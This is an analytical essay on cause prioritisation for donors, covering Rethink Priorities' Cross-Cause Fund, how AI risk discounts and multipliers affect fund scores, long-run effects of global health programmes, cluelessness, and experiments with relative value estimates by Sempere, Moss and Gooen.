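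A donor who especially dislikes causing harm would see an even larger difference between the funds. The "downside critical" profile, which Rethink Priorities offers as an alternative to upside scepticism, multiplies the value of every harmful outcome by five. If the possible gain and harm are equal in size, a project is then worth funding only if its chance of backfiring is below one in six. By the implied figures, Sentinel Bio would keep about four-fifths of its neutral score, while the AI fund's score would be strongly negative.

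### AI's share of the Cross-Cause Fund

The Cross-Cause Fund uses more worldviews than the walkthrough and assumes a larger budget, and its split does include AI. According to commenters' figures, the three catastrophic-risk funds together received about 36% of the launch allocation, so the AI fund's share was smaller. One commenter objected in August 2026 to spending a third of the money on AI risk, but was probably counting biosecurity and nuclear work too. The commenter also thought it "treacherous" even to try to model something so uncertain.

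Rethink Priorities is less confident in the split among these three funds than in the rest of the allocation, because the split depends on highly uncertain assumptions about how much existential risk comes from each area.

Rethink Priorities also says it doesn't give everything to AI because many AI projects are speculative, health programmes help people now, and even a little risk aversion or cluelessness favours a more varied portfolio. It adds that a donor who maximised expected value might put everything into AI, but in its own walkthrough such a donor puts everything into biosecurity. That choice depends on the estimates for each fund and can't be explained by risk aversion.

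The AI estimates also go out of date quickly. Just 10% of the assumed $200 million budget would give AI $20 million, as much as the AI fund raised in its first nine months. The model reduces a fund's score as that fund receives more money, but the rest of the field is growing too. Funders' figures suggest that AI safety spending will rise from about $550 million in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026. If returns to each year's spending are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2026 does less than a third as much good as one in 2025. Faster progress in AI could make extra spending more valuable by making the danger larger or more urgent.

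More money in the field also makes it more likely that someone else would have funded the same project. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this problem but says there is little data on what other funders would have done.

The model also simplifies diminishing returns in a way that matters especially for AI. It applies a single multiplier to each fund, whether extra money makes projects less likely to succeed or more likely to backfire. That multiplier can shrink a positive score towards zero but can't make it negative. But if the chance of backfire is already 49%, raising it by two points would turn the AI fund from slightly beneficial to slightly harmful.

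### The 40% discount on everything else

The launch version cut the scores of all funds outside AI safety by 40% to account for AI's effects on other causes. Chris Leong asked whether the cut covered only extinction or also the chance that AI would change the world so much that today's charities no longer mattered. Marcus Davis replied that he thought 40% was large enough to cover both.

Davis chose the figure informally, by combining his own judgement with answers from several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies. He hoped to improve it with a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing each other's answers.

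The same discount for extinction risk can't suit every fund, because it depends on when the benefits arrive. Suppose a malaria net saves a child who would otherwise live another 60 years, and an AI catastrophe might kill everyone in ten years' time. The catastrophe would remove 50 of those 60 years, so its probability would have to be 48% for extinction alone to justify a 40% discount. At that probability, a project whose benefits all arrive within five years would need no discount, while one whose benefits all arrive after the ten years would need a discount of 48%.

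Raising the discount might seem an easy way to favour AI, but Davis said that even a 90% discount would not move much more money to the AI fund. The March scores help explain why. In units of 10^30, with the risk-neutral profile:

| Discount on funds outside AI safety | Sentinel Bio | AI fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 1.10 |

Discounting the alternatives by 90% only brings the AI fund level with Sentinel Bio. Under the upside-sceptical profile, the AI fund's score is negative, so discounting the alternatives doesn't help it. A 90% discount lowers GiveWell's score from 19,796 to 1,980, but that is still the highest. According to Davis, reducing the value of everything else doesn't make a cautious donor more willing to fund something that is unlikely to succeed.

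Davis also said that a 90% discount would reduce the total for catastrophic-risk work, probably partly because it applies to biosecurity and nuclear work as well. But the discount applies equally to animal and health work, so it doesn't change how these funds rank against each other within a worldview. The rest of the change probably comes from how the model combines worldviews.

### A separate multiplier for each fund

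Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund: our first distribution round*, from summer 2026, describes a discount on funds that don't address AI risk. By November, Rethink Priorities had replaced the discount with a multiplier for each fund. A multiplier of 0.8 means that developments in AI are expected to make the fund 20% less cost-effective, and 1.5 means 50% more. The multiplier leaves out the chance that extinction cuts the benefits short, which the model now handles separately.

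A donor could still end up with the old 40% discount. If there is a 20% chance that extinction prevents a project's benefit, and AI would make the project 25% less effective if people survive, the project keeps 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, of its value. Estimating the two effects separately lets a donor revise one estimate without changing the other.

Separate multipliers can also change how funds outside AI safety rank against each other. Suppose an animal fund scores 12 and a biosecurity fund scores 10 under one worldview. A 40% discount on both lowers the scores to 7.2 and 6, so the animal fund stays ahead. If the animal fund's original score is instead multiplied by 0.7 and the biosecurity fund's by 1.2, the scores become 8.4 and 12, which puts biosecurity first.

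One view in a discussion of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* is that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to making biological weapons. If AI removes that obstacle, some projects against such weapons become much more valuable, so a biosecurity multiplier might exceed 1. Davis had made a similar point about protective equipment, and said before the change that he could imagine biosecurity and nuclear work having their own discounts.

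The AI fund can also have a multiplier above 1, for instance if better AI tools speed up safety research. But a multiplier can't change the sign of a score, so if a worldview gives the AI fund a negative score, doubling the fund's effectiveness makes that score twice as negative.

### What would justify giving mostly to AI

Some funders give AI a far larger share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks and humanity's long-term prospects, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. Roughly 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Some grantees work in more than one area, so the AI share could be between 82% and 89%.

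Part of the difference arises because the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't divide its money among hens, malaria nets and existential risk. Its 86% for AI is therefore better compared with AI's share of the Cross-Cause Fund's catastrophic-risk money than with AI's share of the whole fund.

Within catastrophic risk, modest changes to the March inputs could justify a similar split. Lowering the AI fund's chance of backfire from 49% to 30% would make it twice as good as Sentinel Bio. If AI's share of total extinction risk also rose from half to four-fifths, and each project still removed the same share of the risk it targets, the AI fund would be eight times as good. Even a risk-neutral funder who thought AI grants were only twice as good could reasonably put nearly everything into them, because a $34 million round is small beside the $1.8 billion that the field expects to spend in 2026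 and would hardly reduce the value of the next AI grant.

Choosing individual grants might also lower the chance of backfire if the funder can recognise harmful ones in advance. A donor to a pooled fund has to accept its mix of projects.

Another argument for concentrating on AI is that it will soon make other work pointless, either by solving the problems or by killing everyone. However, a campaign that frees hens from cages next year does good even if AI transforms farming in ten years, and a 10% chance of extinction leaves most of the value of other work intact. A reader of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* objected that even if other work isn't useless, donors should ask whether they could do substantially more good with something else.

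For a donor who accepts the Cross-Cause Fund's mix of worldviews, better AI estimates alone probably wouldn't raise AI's share to 86%. If the AI fund took all the money now going to catastrophic risks, it would have about 36%. For the share to go much higher, worldviews that now favour animals or global health would have to favour AI instead, and many of them give no weight to the distant future or discount long shots. Otherwise, the donor would have to give those worldviews less credence, or choose an aggregation method such as maximising expected choiceworthiness, which lets one worldview's enormous scores outweigh the others.

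## Do global health programmes also change the long-run future?

The comparisons so far include existential risk work's effect on the whole future, but for malaria nets they include only the lives saved and the incomes raised. A child who survives malaria will grow up, work, buy food and perhaps have children, all of which may slightly change the world for people born much later. Charity researchers use the term "flow-through effects" for the indirect, later effects of an intervention beyond its intended benefit.

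Leaving out the long-run effects of global health programmes could bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose the future holds 10^14 lives, and saving a life with bed nets also lowers extinction risk by one in a trillion. The nets then save 100 future lives in expectation for every child saved. If saving a life raises the risk by the same amount instead, the expected loss is 100 future lives per child saved.

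### How large the effect would have to be

If $1 billion of direct work cuts existential risk by one basis point, a health programme has to match that with the 200,000 lives it could save for the same money, at $5,000 each. Each life would have to lower extinction risk by

**0.0001 ÷ 200,000 = 5 × 10^-10**

or one in two billion. The figure depends on the price of direct work:

| Cost of a basis point through direct work | Cut in extinction risk needed per life saved |
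|---|---|
| $100 million | 5 × 10^-9 |
| $1 billion | 5 × 10^-10 |
| $20 billion | 2.5 × 10^-11 |

The calculation leaves out the value of the saved life, an omission that hardly matters if the future is vast. A donor who counts only people alive today would value a 5 × 10^-10 cut in existential risk at four lives. The health programme saves one life directly, so it would need to make up only the other three.

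Suppose that existential risk this century is one in six and that the 8 billion people now alive remove all of it, each contributing equally. Each person then lowers the risk by about 2 × 10^-11. A saved child would have to contribute 24 times as much to match direct work at $1 billion per basis point. An equal share would almost be enough at Ajeya Cotra's figure of $20 billion per basis point. These assumptions favour bed nets, because humanity is unlikely to remove the whole risk, and most of the children whom nets save live far from the laboratories and governments that control dangerous technology. A few people may have a very large effect on the risk, but the average already includes them.

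### More people and more farm animals

The most obvious way global health programmes could change the long-run future is by affecting population growth. GiveWell knew that populations tend to grow more slowly where fewer children die, but not whether lower mortality causes smaller families or simply accompanies economic development, so it commissioned the researcher David Roodman to review the evidence.

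In the early 1950s, the average woman in a developing country had 6.1 children and lost 1.8 of them before they turned 15. By 2005–10 she had 2.7 and lost 0.21. Births fell about twice as much as deaths, but Roodman (2014), in *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility*, rejects the inference that each life saved prevented two births. Education and rising incomes can reduce both births and deaths, and a woman who has fewer children also has fewer to lose. Family planning campaigns also reduce births. Fertility in Kenya, which adopted a population policy early, fell from 7.6 to 5.0 births per woman in twenty years, while in neighbouring Uganda it fell only from 7.1 to 6.7.

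After weighing historical records, comparisons between countries and studies of individual families, Roodman concludes that the effect rarely exceeds one birth prevented per life saved, and that it depends on how far couples already limit their families:

| Setting | Births prevented per life saved | People added by saving 100 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Family size approaching two children or fewer | Nearly 1 | Close to none |
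| Couples do little to limit births, as in Niger and Mali | 0.33 to 0.5 | 50 to 67 |

In the first setting, parents aim for a certain family size, so they have another child if one dies. In the second, the link is mainly biological, because a mother whose baby dies stops breastfeeding and can conceive again sooner. Bed nets may also increase births directly, since a woman without malaria is more likely to carry a pregnancy to term.

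Roodman calls the evidence fragmentary, and these ratios are his judgement rather than a measurement. If they are roughly right, saving a child in most countries barely changes the later population. That weakens both the fear that saving lives leads to overcrowding and the hope that a survivor's descendants will multiply the benefit. Where the population does grow, extinction risk could rise or fall, because more people means more scientists but also more pollution and more people who could misuse a pathogen.

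Extra people and higher incomes also increase the number of farm animals. Suppose a child whose life is saved eats two chickens a year for 60 years, and each chicken lived for six weeks. That is about 14 years of chicken life. If those years were as bad as a chicken's life can be, and a chicken's welfare range is 0.29 of a human's (Laura Duffy's average for hens), the harm equals about 4 healthy human years, compared with the 60 the child gained. At 20 chickens a year, the harm equals about 40 years, or 1.4 years with Duffy's lowest range of 0.01. The harm is also smaller if the parents have one fewer child as a result, because the survivor then eats roughly what that child would have eaten. These effects mostly fall within one lifetime, so they would matter for the distant future only if they changed how later generations treat animals.

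### General empowerment or targeted work

Holden Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013) that people who become richer, healthier and better educated go on to solve problems that nobody had in mind when helping them. Nearly every measure of the quality of life has improved since the Industrial Revolution. US emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, rose sharply in the mid-twentieth century and then fell far below their peak. Environmentalism, civil rights movements and large-scale foreign aid all grew as societies became wealthier, so development may improve institutions as well as incomes.

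Karnofsky accepted that humanity might face less catastrophic risk if it had never developed modern technology, but he thought faster progress from here was safer than slower. He also thought it conceivable that a donor who cared only about women's education would do best to buy bed nets.

Toby Ord agreed that indirect effects could exceed direct ones, but he doubted the argument. Richer countries are better off in many ways, but that correlation doesn't show how much their wealth contributed. Ord also considered attempts to speed up growth in poor countries the main failure in the history of aid. Karnofsky thought the evidence on this was inconclusive, since the countries with the most obstacles to growth tend to attract the most aid. Ord's most important point was that an indirect effect can be good and still be tiny compared with the direct one. Karnofsky replied that he had only meant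 to show that the comparison was less clear than it looked.

Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether flow-through effects should change donors' priorities at all. If one project does ten times as much direct good as another, he would expect it to do about ten times as much indirect good, unless the people it helps are in a better or worse position to help others. He also thought a project usually does more for the problem it targets than unrelated projects do. A donor worried about asteroids or new diseases should therefore expect more from asteroid tracking or disease surveillance than from bed nets. He found it more plausible that general progress could be the best way to pursue a very broad aim, such as making the future go better.

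Karnofsky answered with two imaginary problems. A donor has a 10% chance of solving the first, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving the second, which would save a million. The expected direct benefit is 100 lives from trying the first and 1,000 from trying the second. He then assumed that each person saved has a 1% chance of taking on the remaining problem, with the same odds of success as the donor. Solving the first problem would then produce ten new problem-solvers on average, who together would have about a 1% chance of solving the second.

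Karnofsky concluded that the first problem was about ten times better to work on. He overlooked the 90% chance that the donor fails to solve it. With that included, the first problem is worth 100 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 1,100 lives, which is nearly the same as the second. Beckstead at first called the example an edge case, but later decided that it might apply where success is all-or-nothing and changes the world, which is true of preventing extinction.

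The same reasoning applies to malaria nets. The lowest estimate in the microdoom models is that a career in AI safety lowers existential risk by 10 in a million. At that rate, nets would reduce the risk as cost-effectively as direct work at $1 billion per basis point if one in every 20,000 children they saved took up such a career. If 10,000 people worldwide now do this work, that is one person in 800,000, so the saved children would have to be 40 times as likely as the average person to join them.

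### When growth lowers extinction risk

Economic growth could affect the future through many more people than the few who work on existential risk. Its effect on extinction risk is hard to predict, because growth pays for both dangerous technology and protection against it. Aschenbrenner modelled this trade-off in an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* and found that faster growth during a time of perils raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chance of surviving in the long run. In the version he later wrote with the economist Philip Trammell (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), danger depends on the level of technology, which they believe answers Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft.

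The basic argument needs only one equation:

**total risk = the sum over all levels of technology of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)**

The chance of survival is e^(−total risk). Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is 0.1 and the chance of getting through is 90.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 95.1%. Faster progress may still seem like a mistake to people living at the time, because more dangerous technologies arrive sooner. And if no later stage is safe enough, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances.

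Trammell and Aschenbrenner then give a reason to expect safer stages. As in the earlier draft, people spend more on safety as they grow richer. A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, so the yearly risk first rises with technology and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in pollution. In an illustrative simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's simulated chance of long-term survival is 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

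Several assumptions decide whether faster growth helps:

- **The value of extra consumption.** Doubling people's consumption has to reduce the value of another dollar by more than half. Otherwise, in this model, safety spending never rises fast enough and a catastrophe eventually happens at any rate of growth.
- **The source of danger.** Some risks come from having a technology and others from developing it. For the second kind, with safety policy fixed, faster progress lowers the total risk only if doubling the speed less than doubles the yearly risk. If it exactly doubles the yearly risk, the danger is twice as great for half as long and the total stays the same.
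- **Which technologies advance.** The argument covers progress across the board. Speeding up the engineering of pathogens without speeding up vaccines could raise the total risk.
- **The quality of policy.** Trammell and Aschenbrenner still assume the best possible safety policy, but acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of falling behind a rival, or of being conquered, can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people become. In a revised paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more cautiously that the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, but that growth beyond that rate trades safety for consumption. *The Returns to Science in the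 Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) instead concludes from standard economic models that, other things being equal, richer societies should give safety more weight relative to growth.

Even if growth does lower extinction risk, health programmes would have to produce a lot of it. In the simulation, a ten-year leap cuts the risk by 70 basis points, so a cut of one basis point takes about 52 days of extra progress. A cut of 5 × 10^-10 takes about 23 seconds, and each life saved would have to move the whole world's technology forward by that much. At 2% growth, being 23 seconds ahead would permanently raise world output of $100 trillion by about $1.4 million a year. A survivor who earns $1,000 a year adds less than a thousandth of that, and only during their working life. On these figures, nets would match direct risk work through their effect on growth only if direct work cost more than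 $1 trillion per basis point.

The gap may be even wider, because the simulation describes countries advanced enough to deploy technology that threatens humanity, and higher incomes in rural Uganda would hardly change how much those countries spend on safety. Total output also leaves out the rare survivor who makes an important discovery or changes a government's policy. To close the gap, though, such people would have to be common enough to raise the average more than a thousandfold.

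### Suspicious convergence

Some donors accept that the far future matters most and then argue that their favourite health charity is also the best way to improve it. Gregory Lewis calls this "suspicious convergence". In his example, a man claims that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend says she cares about human welfare, he claims that giving to the opera is best for that too.

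Lewis doesn't deny that good things tend to go together, but he argues that when there are many options and two goals are only loosely related, the best option for one goal is seldom the best for the other. Fast serves help tennis players win, for example, but the player with the fastest serve is rarely the best player. A charity that GiveWell chose for saving children cheaply may also be good for the distant future, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the best.

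The argument from flow-through effects should also change which health programmes a donor supports. Karnofsky noted that it makes it especially valuable to help people who are well placed to help others. A donor who believed this might fund scholarships for future scientists instead of nets for infants. Donors who cite long-run effects but keep funding the same programmes have probably not followed their own argument. Lewis admits that he once made such arguments for global poverty work. He also accepts that a biased person can be right, so his warning is a reason to check the argument but does not refute it.

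### Cluelessness

The long-run effects of global health programmes are difficult to check. In *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), a phone call transcript, Paul Christiano urged more research on the long-run effects of reducing poverty and speeding up technology, because people understood so little about them. Another participant wanted GiveWell to ask how lower infant mortality might change a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky agreed that these questions were very important but expected the research to produce guesses that he would not trust enough to act on.

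The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that this ignorance comes in two forms. Helping a stranger across the road may delay a driver by a few seconds and so change which child the driver later conceives. That child might become a tyrant, but the delay is just as likely to prevent a tyrant's birth, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it should trouble anyone.

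Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. There are real arguments that saving lives helps the long-run future and real arguments that it does harm, and they aren't symmetrical. For example, a growing population may produce more inventors, but it may also put more pressure on the climate. Nobody has good grounds for saying which effect is larger, or that they are exactly equal. If the evidence is consistent with each life saved raising or lowering extinction risk by up to 10^-11, and there could be 10^14 future lives, then the expected value of saving one child could be anywhere from 1,000 lives lost to 1,000 lives saved, and better data on bed nets would not narrow that range.

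One reply is that donors still have to act, so they should use their best guess. Someone who thinks people generally do more good than harm has a reason to lean towards a positive effect, and being able to imagine a harm is no reason to expect it. This is sensible advice for everyday choices, but the range of possible long-run effects is so wide that a slight change in the best guess can turn a large benefit into a large harm, and reasonable people may disagree about which to expect.

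Donors could instead ignore any effect they cannot estimate. To be consistent, they would then have to consider ignoring the distant benefits of risk work too. If they did, they would be back to counting only people alive today, and a basis point would again be worth at most $4 billion.

Greaves has some sympathy for a third response, which is to choose projects whose long-run effects are easier to predict. Preventing extinction is an obvious candidate, because extinction is permanent. But this helps only if donors can tell whether a project lowers the risk. If the chance of backfire could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and a backfire does as much harm as a success does good, donors would be clueless about that project too, because its expected effect could be anywhere from 40% of its full benefit to a net harm equal to 20% of it.

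### Soil animals and the year 2526

Rethink Priorities' 2026 model has a cluelessness factor for each period but leaves out flow-through effects, which Rethink Priorities has made it a priority to add later in the year. Including these effects could change the scores greatly. In the March data, Sentinel Bio scores about 10^31 and GiveWell's fund about 20,000. If GiveWell's grants lowered extinction risk by even a millionth as much per dollar as Sentinel Bio's, GiveWell's score would rise to about 10^25. If they raised the risk by that much, its score would fall to about −10^25. In either case, the value of saving children's lives would be a negligible part of the score. Sentinel Bio would still rank first, but anyone using a worldview to compare GiveWell with the animal funds would be comparing guesses about their effects on extinction.

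A debate under the launch post in May 2026 showed how hard it is to decide which indirect effects to include. Vasco Grilo pointed out that changing hens' conditions changes how much feed they need, which affects how much land farmers use and how many ants and termites live in the soil. He estimated that cage-free campaigns affect these insects much more than they help hens, but he had little idea whether the effect on the insects was good or bad. A donor who strongly dislikes causing harm might then prefer doing nothing to funding the campaigns. Grilo himself preferred more research on comparing welfare across species.

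Duffy replied that Rethink Priorities was deeply uncertain about both the size and the direction of such effects, and had no framework for treating them equally across all causes. Grilo answered that the model already counted effects more than 500 years away, which also seemed very uncertain to him. Nick Laing agreed that the two kinds of effect were comparable, but said he would model neither.

Duffy defended the difference by arguing that researchers have established ways of modelling extinction risk over long periods, and that people who work on it at least agree that ending human civilisation would be bad. For soil animals, she said, even the direction of the effect is unknown. She added that sceptical donors could reasonably set the weight on distant periods to zero. Grilo was not persuaded, arguing that researchers know feed affects land use and could represent what they don't know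 with wide probability distributions.

Duffy's first reason justifies what her team could build in the time available, but an established method may still give unreliable answers. Her second reason is stronger, but it shows only that extinction is bad, not that a particular grant makes it less likely. For the AI fund, the March scores imply that the chance of harm is close to one half, so donors may know little more about whether the fund reduces extinction risk than they do about the ants.

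Marcus Davis wants to add indirect effects without rewarding or penalising causes just because they have more or less data, and without letting deeply uncertain effects dominate every score. Grilo asked what would happen if donors should in fact be unsure whether almost any intervention is better than nothing. Donors could not learn this from a model designed to avoid that conclusion.

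## Can projects be compared without a common unit?

A funder choosing between two AI safety fellowships needs to know which would do more good and by roughly how much, but not how many years of life either would save. A relative value estimate gives this comparison directly, usually as a range, such as "A is 2 to 8 times as valuable as B". The funder can then account for costs. If A is four times as valuable as B and costs twice as much, it is twice as cost-effective.

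Relative estimates are also less sensitive to disputes about how large the future will be. If the funder decides that the future is a thousand times larger than it had thought, both fellowships become a thousand times as valuable, and the ratio between them stays the same.

### Repairing judgements that conflict

Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who posts as NunoSempere, has tested this approach with an app that shows people two items at a time. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, describes the procedure:

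1. Choose a reference item and give it a value of 1.
2. Ask a person how many times as valuable one item is as another, and repeat this for many pairs.
3. Find the chains of answers that link each item to the reference, and multiply the ratios along each chain.
4. Combine the results for each item by taking their geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product.
5. Compare the chains to see how consistent the person was.

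Suppose someone judges that project A is worth 10 times as much as B, that B is worth 5 times as much as C, and that A is worth 20 times as much as C. The first two judgments imply that A is worth 50 times as much as C, so the three cannot all be right. The geometric mean of 50 and 20 gives A a value of about 32 times that of C.

Sempere's method uses only chains that run steadily up or down in value, so it leaves B at 5. A is then only 6.3 times as valuable as B, which means that the judgement "A = 10B" has changed a lot and "B = 5C" has not changed at all. The statistician Jonas Moss proposes a more even repair. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, takes the logarithm of every ratio and finds the values that fit all the answers with the smallest total squared error:

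| Ratio | Original judgement | Geometric mean of chains | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| B to C | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |
| A to C | 20 | 32 | 27 |

The original answers disagree by a factor of 2.5 (50 against 20). Least squares spreads the correction equally, changing each answer by a factor of about 1.36, the cube root of 2.5. If the person gives ranges, the method can give less weight to answers with wider ranges. For example, if the range for A to C were twice as wide as the others on a logarithmic scale, that answer would receive two-thirds of the correction, and A would be worth 37 times as much as C.

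Neither repair shows which answer was wrong. The person might have overlooked something about B, in which case asking them again would be better than averaging.

Fifteen projects form 105 possible pairs, but 14 well-chosen comparisons are enough to link them all. Further comparisons help reveal and reduce errors. Moss advises people not to try to be consistent while answering. If they work out each answer from the previous ones, an early mistake spreads through the rest, and the extra comparisons no longer provide a check.

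### Uncertainty that two projects share

People can know the ratio between two projects much better than they know the value of either. Suppose two fellowships train AI safety researchers, and each researcher averts somewhere between 0.01 and 10 microdooms (one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe). Fellowship B trains 10 researchers, and fellowship A trains 10 to 30. All the ranges below are 90% ranges:

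| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Microdooms averted by B | 0.1 to 100 |
| Microdooms averted by A | 0.17 to 180 |
| A ÷ B, if a researcher's value is the same for both | 1 to 3 |
| A ÷ B, if the two values are unrelated | 0.013 to 240 |

Each fellowship's value is uncertain by a factor of about 1,000. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the value of a researcher, which cancels out of the ratio between the two fellowships. Someone who saw only the first two rows and treated them as independent would give A a 57% chance of being better, but the correct figure is 95%. The separate draws in Rethink Priorities' 2023 model had the same effect.

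The cancellation works only if the shared input is the same for both projects. If A admits undergraduates and B admits experienced engineers, their researchers may differ in value, and the ratio becomes less certain.

In 2023 Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit that develops estimation tools, proposed storing this kind of information in small computer programs called "relative value functions." A user enters any two items, and the program returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values.

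Gooen's example compares $1, $5, a 0.001% chance of death and a 0.005% chance of death. Someone enters three estimates into a program: $5 is worth 4.7 to 5 times as much as $1, avoiding the smaller chance of death is worth $10 to $10,000, and the larger chance is 4.7 to 5 times as bad as the smaller. The program can then compare any pair. It gives a very wide range for $5 against a chance of death but a narrow range for $5 against $1, because it reuses the same random draws wherever an input appears twice. A list of 100 projects would need roughly 100 such estimates instead of 4,950 separate comparisons.

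One commenter said the full table seemed redundant, since anyone who knows how each item compares with $1 can divide to get all the other ratios. Gooen replied that this works only if the list also records how the uncertainties are related, which lists in a single unit almost never do. A common unit such as the DALY is therefore one column of a larger table, and that column is usually published without the information needed to rebuild the rest.

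Different people can also write functions for different sets of projects and combine them later if the sets overlap. A biosecurity expert and an AI expert might each rank 50 projects and need only one project in common. Any error in valuing that project would affect every comparison between the two fields, but not the rankings within each field.

### What happened when researchers tried it

In Sempere's first experiment, six researchers from the effective altruism movement each spent one to two hours comparing 15 pieces of writing. They were Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Gooen. The items ranged from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory. The reference item was a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people make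 it a target.

The researchers ranked the items in fairly similar orders but disagreed greatly about how much more valuable some were than others. Moorhouse's most valuable item was worth about 10^5 times as much as his least valuable one, while Leech's ratio was more than 10^12. A commenter defended a ratio of 10^11 between Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a short wiki entry by arguing that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times as important and contained 1,000 times as many new points. Each factor may be reasonable, but multiplying them assumes that they are independent, and a book may have more readers partly because it contains more new points.

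The researchers also contradicted themselves. One chain of Yagudin's answers made an item 400 times (2 × 100 × 2) as valuable as another, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly. Leech was trying to be consistent, but the values of one pair of items still differed by a factor of 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

Sempere had hoped to use the group's combined answers as a standard for judging new projects, but these results made him more sceptical. Moss reanalysed the data and was more impressed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the six researchers scored 0.70 overall, and pairs of them scored between 0.40 and 0.91. For five of the six, a typical answer differed from that person's best-fitting values by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's typical error was a factor of 9, but it fell to 2.4 when Moss removed four unusual answers.

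The agreement score overstates how much the group agreed, because the items were so different. Almost anyone would rate Shannon's paper far above a forum comment, and a few obvious gaps like that raise the score. Funders mostly have to choose between similar projects, where the remaining disagreement matters more. Even with all six people's answers combined, Moss's 95% range for Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference.

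The second experiment, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), used real grants. Sempere asked six people to value nine grants in hindsight, allowing for the chance that someone else would have paid for the work. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla took part again, along with Daniel Filan and one anonymous participant. They gave ranges this time, and most of them used both the app and a tree, in which they compared each grant with a typical grant of its kind and then compared those typical grants with a year's work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

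A participant's two ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. For five of the grants, this happened in 9 of 25 cases. Two participants accounted for eight of the nine, so part of the problem may be how some people set ranges. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow.

About a month later, most of the group discussed the grants for an hour and then gave new estimates, which mostly agreed. The six final ranges for a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI all overlapped, but overlap is a weak test of agreement when ranges are this wide. One ran from 0.1 to 1,000, and another ran from −16 to 54, so one participant thought the grant might have done harm. Sempere treats the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, since the participants may have learned from each other or given in to social pressure.

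The participants may also have relied too much on Sempere, who had sent them a briefing that included some of his opinions of the grants. Some complained about this, but others found it useful. He would now give people the facts, ask for their estimates, and only then offer his opinions. He also suggests asking a separate group to value the same grants independently, to see whether the agreement extends beyond the people in the discussion.

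For comparison, Sempere directly estimated the impact of the Oxford group that is now the Centre for the Governance of AI. He guessed a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then come from Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the British company responsible. He assumed that in that case the group's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He gives the result as a reduction in existential risk of 8.1 basis points, but 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 is 16 basis points. He seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the guesses with ranges, the estimate rose to 52 basis points.

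Even the estimate of 16 basis points looks far too high. The grant was for about $430,000, so if it deserved just a tenth of the credit, it reduced risk at about $265,000 per basis point, a seventh of the lowest cost in Sempere's own benchmark for AI safety research. The direct method makes this easy to investigate. The doubtful step is the five-point improvement, which Sempere based mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe, who had led the group, held a senior post at DeepMind. Critics have much less to examine when a participant says only that one grant is worth three times as much as another. Sempere therefore recommends direct estimates for important decisions and relative ones for smaller decisions that would otherwise get no estimate.

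The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or about three to five hours per grant. He calculated that, at that rate, the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers could evaluate all the grants the effective altruism movement makes in a year, which he estimated at 300 to 1,000.

Language models could reduce the labour further. Gooen suggested in 2023 that they might write relative value functions or help people write them. The Impact List website already uses them for most of its estimates, though these are in absolute units. A language model can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but its answers may all share the same bias, so their consistency would be poor evidence that they were right. People would still need to check a sample of the answers against independent judgements.

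### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used relative judgements to allocate tens of millions of dollars, most of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which 12 evaluators, called recommenders, advised Tallinn on his grants.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at every level of funding. The recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would do no good, and the shape of the curve in between. The values have no unit. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that a computer program then takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 from that recommender's budget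 to the applicant whose next dollar they value most, given what every applicant has already received.

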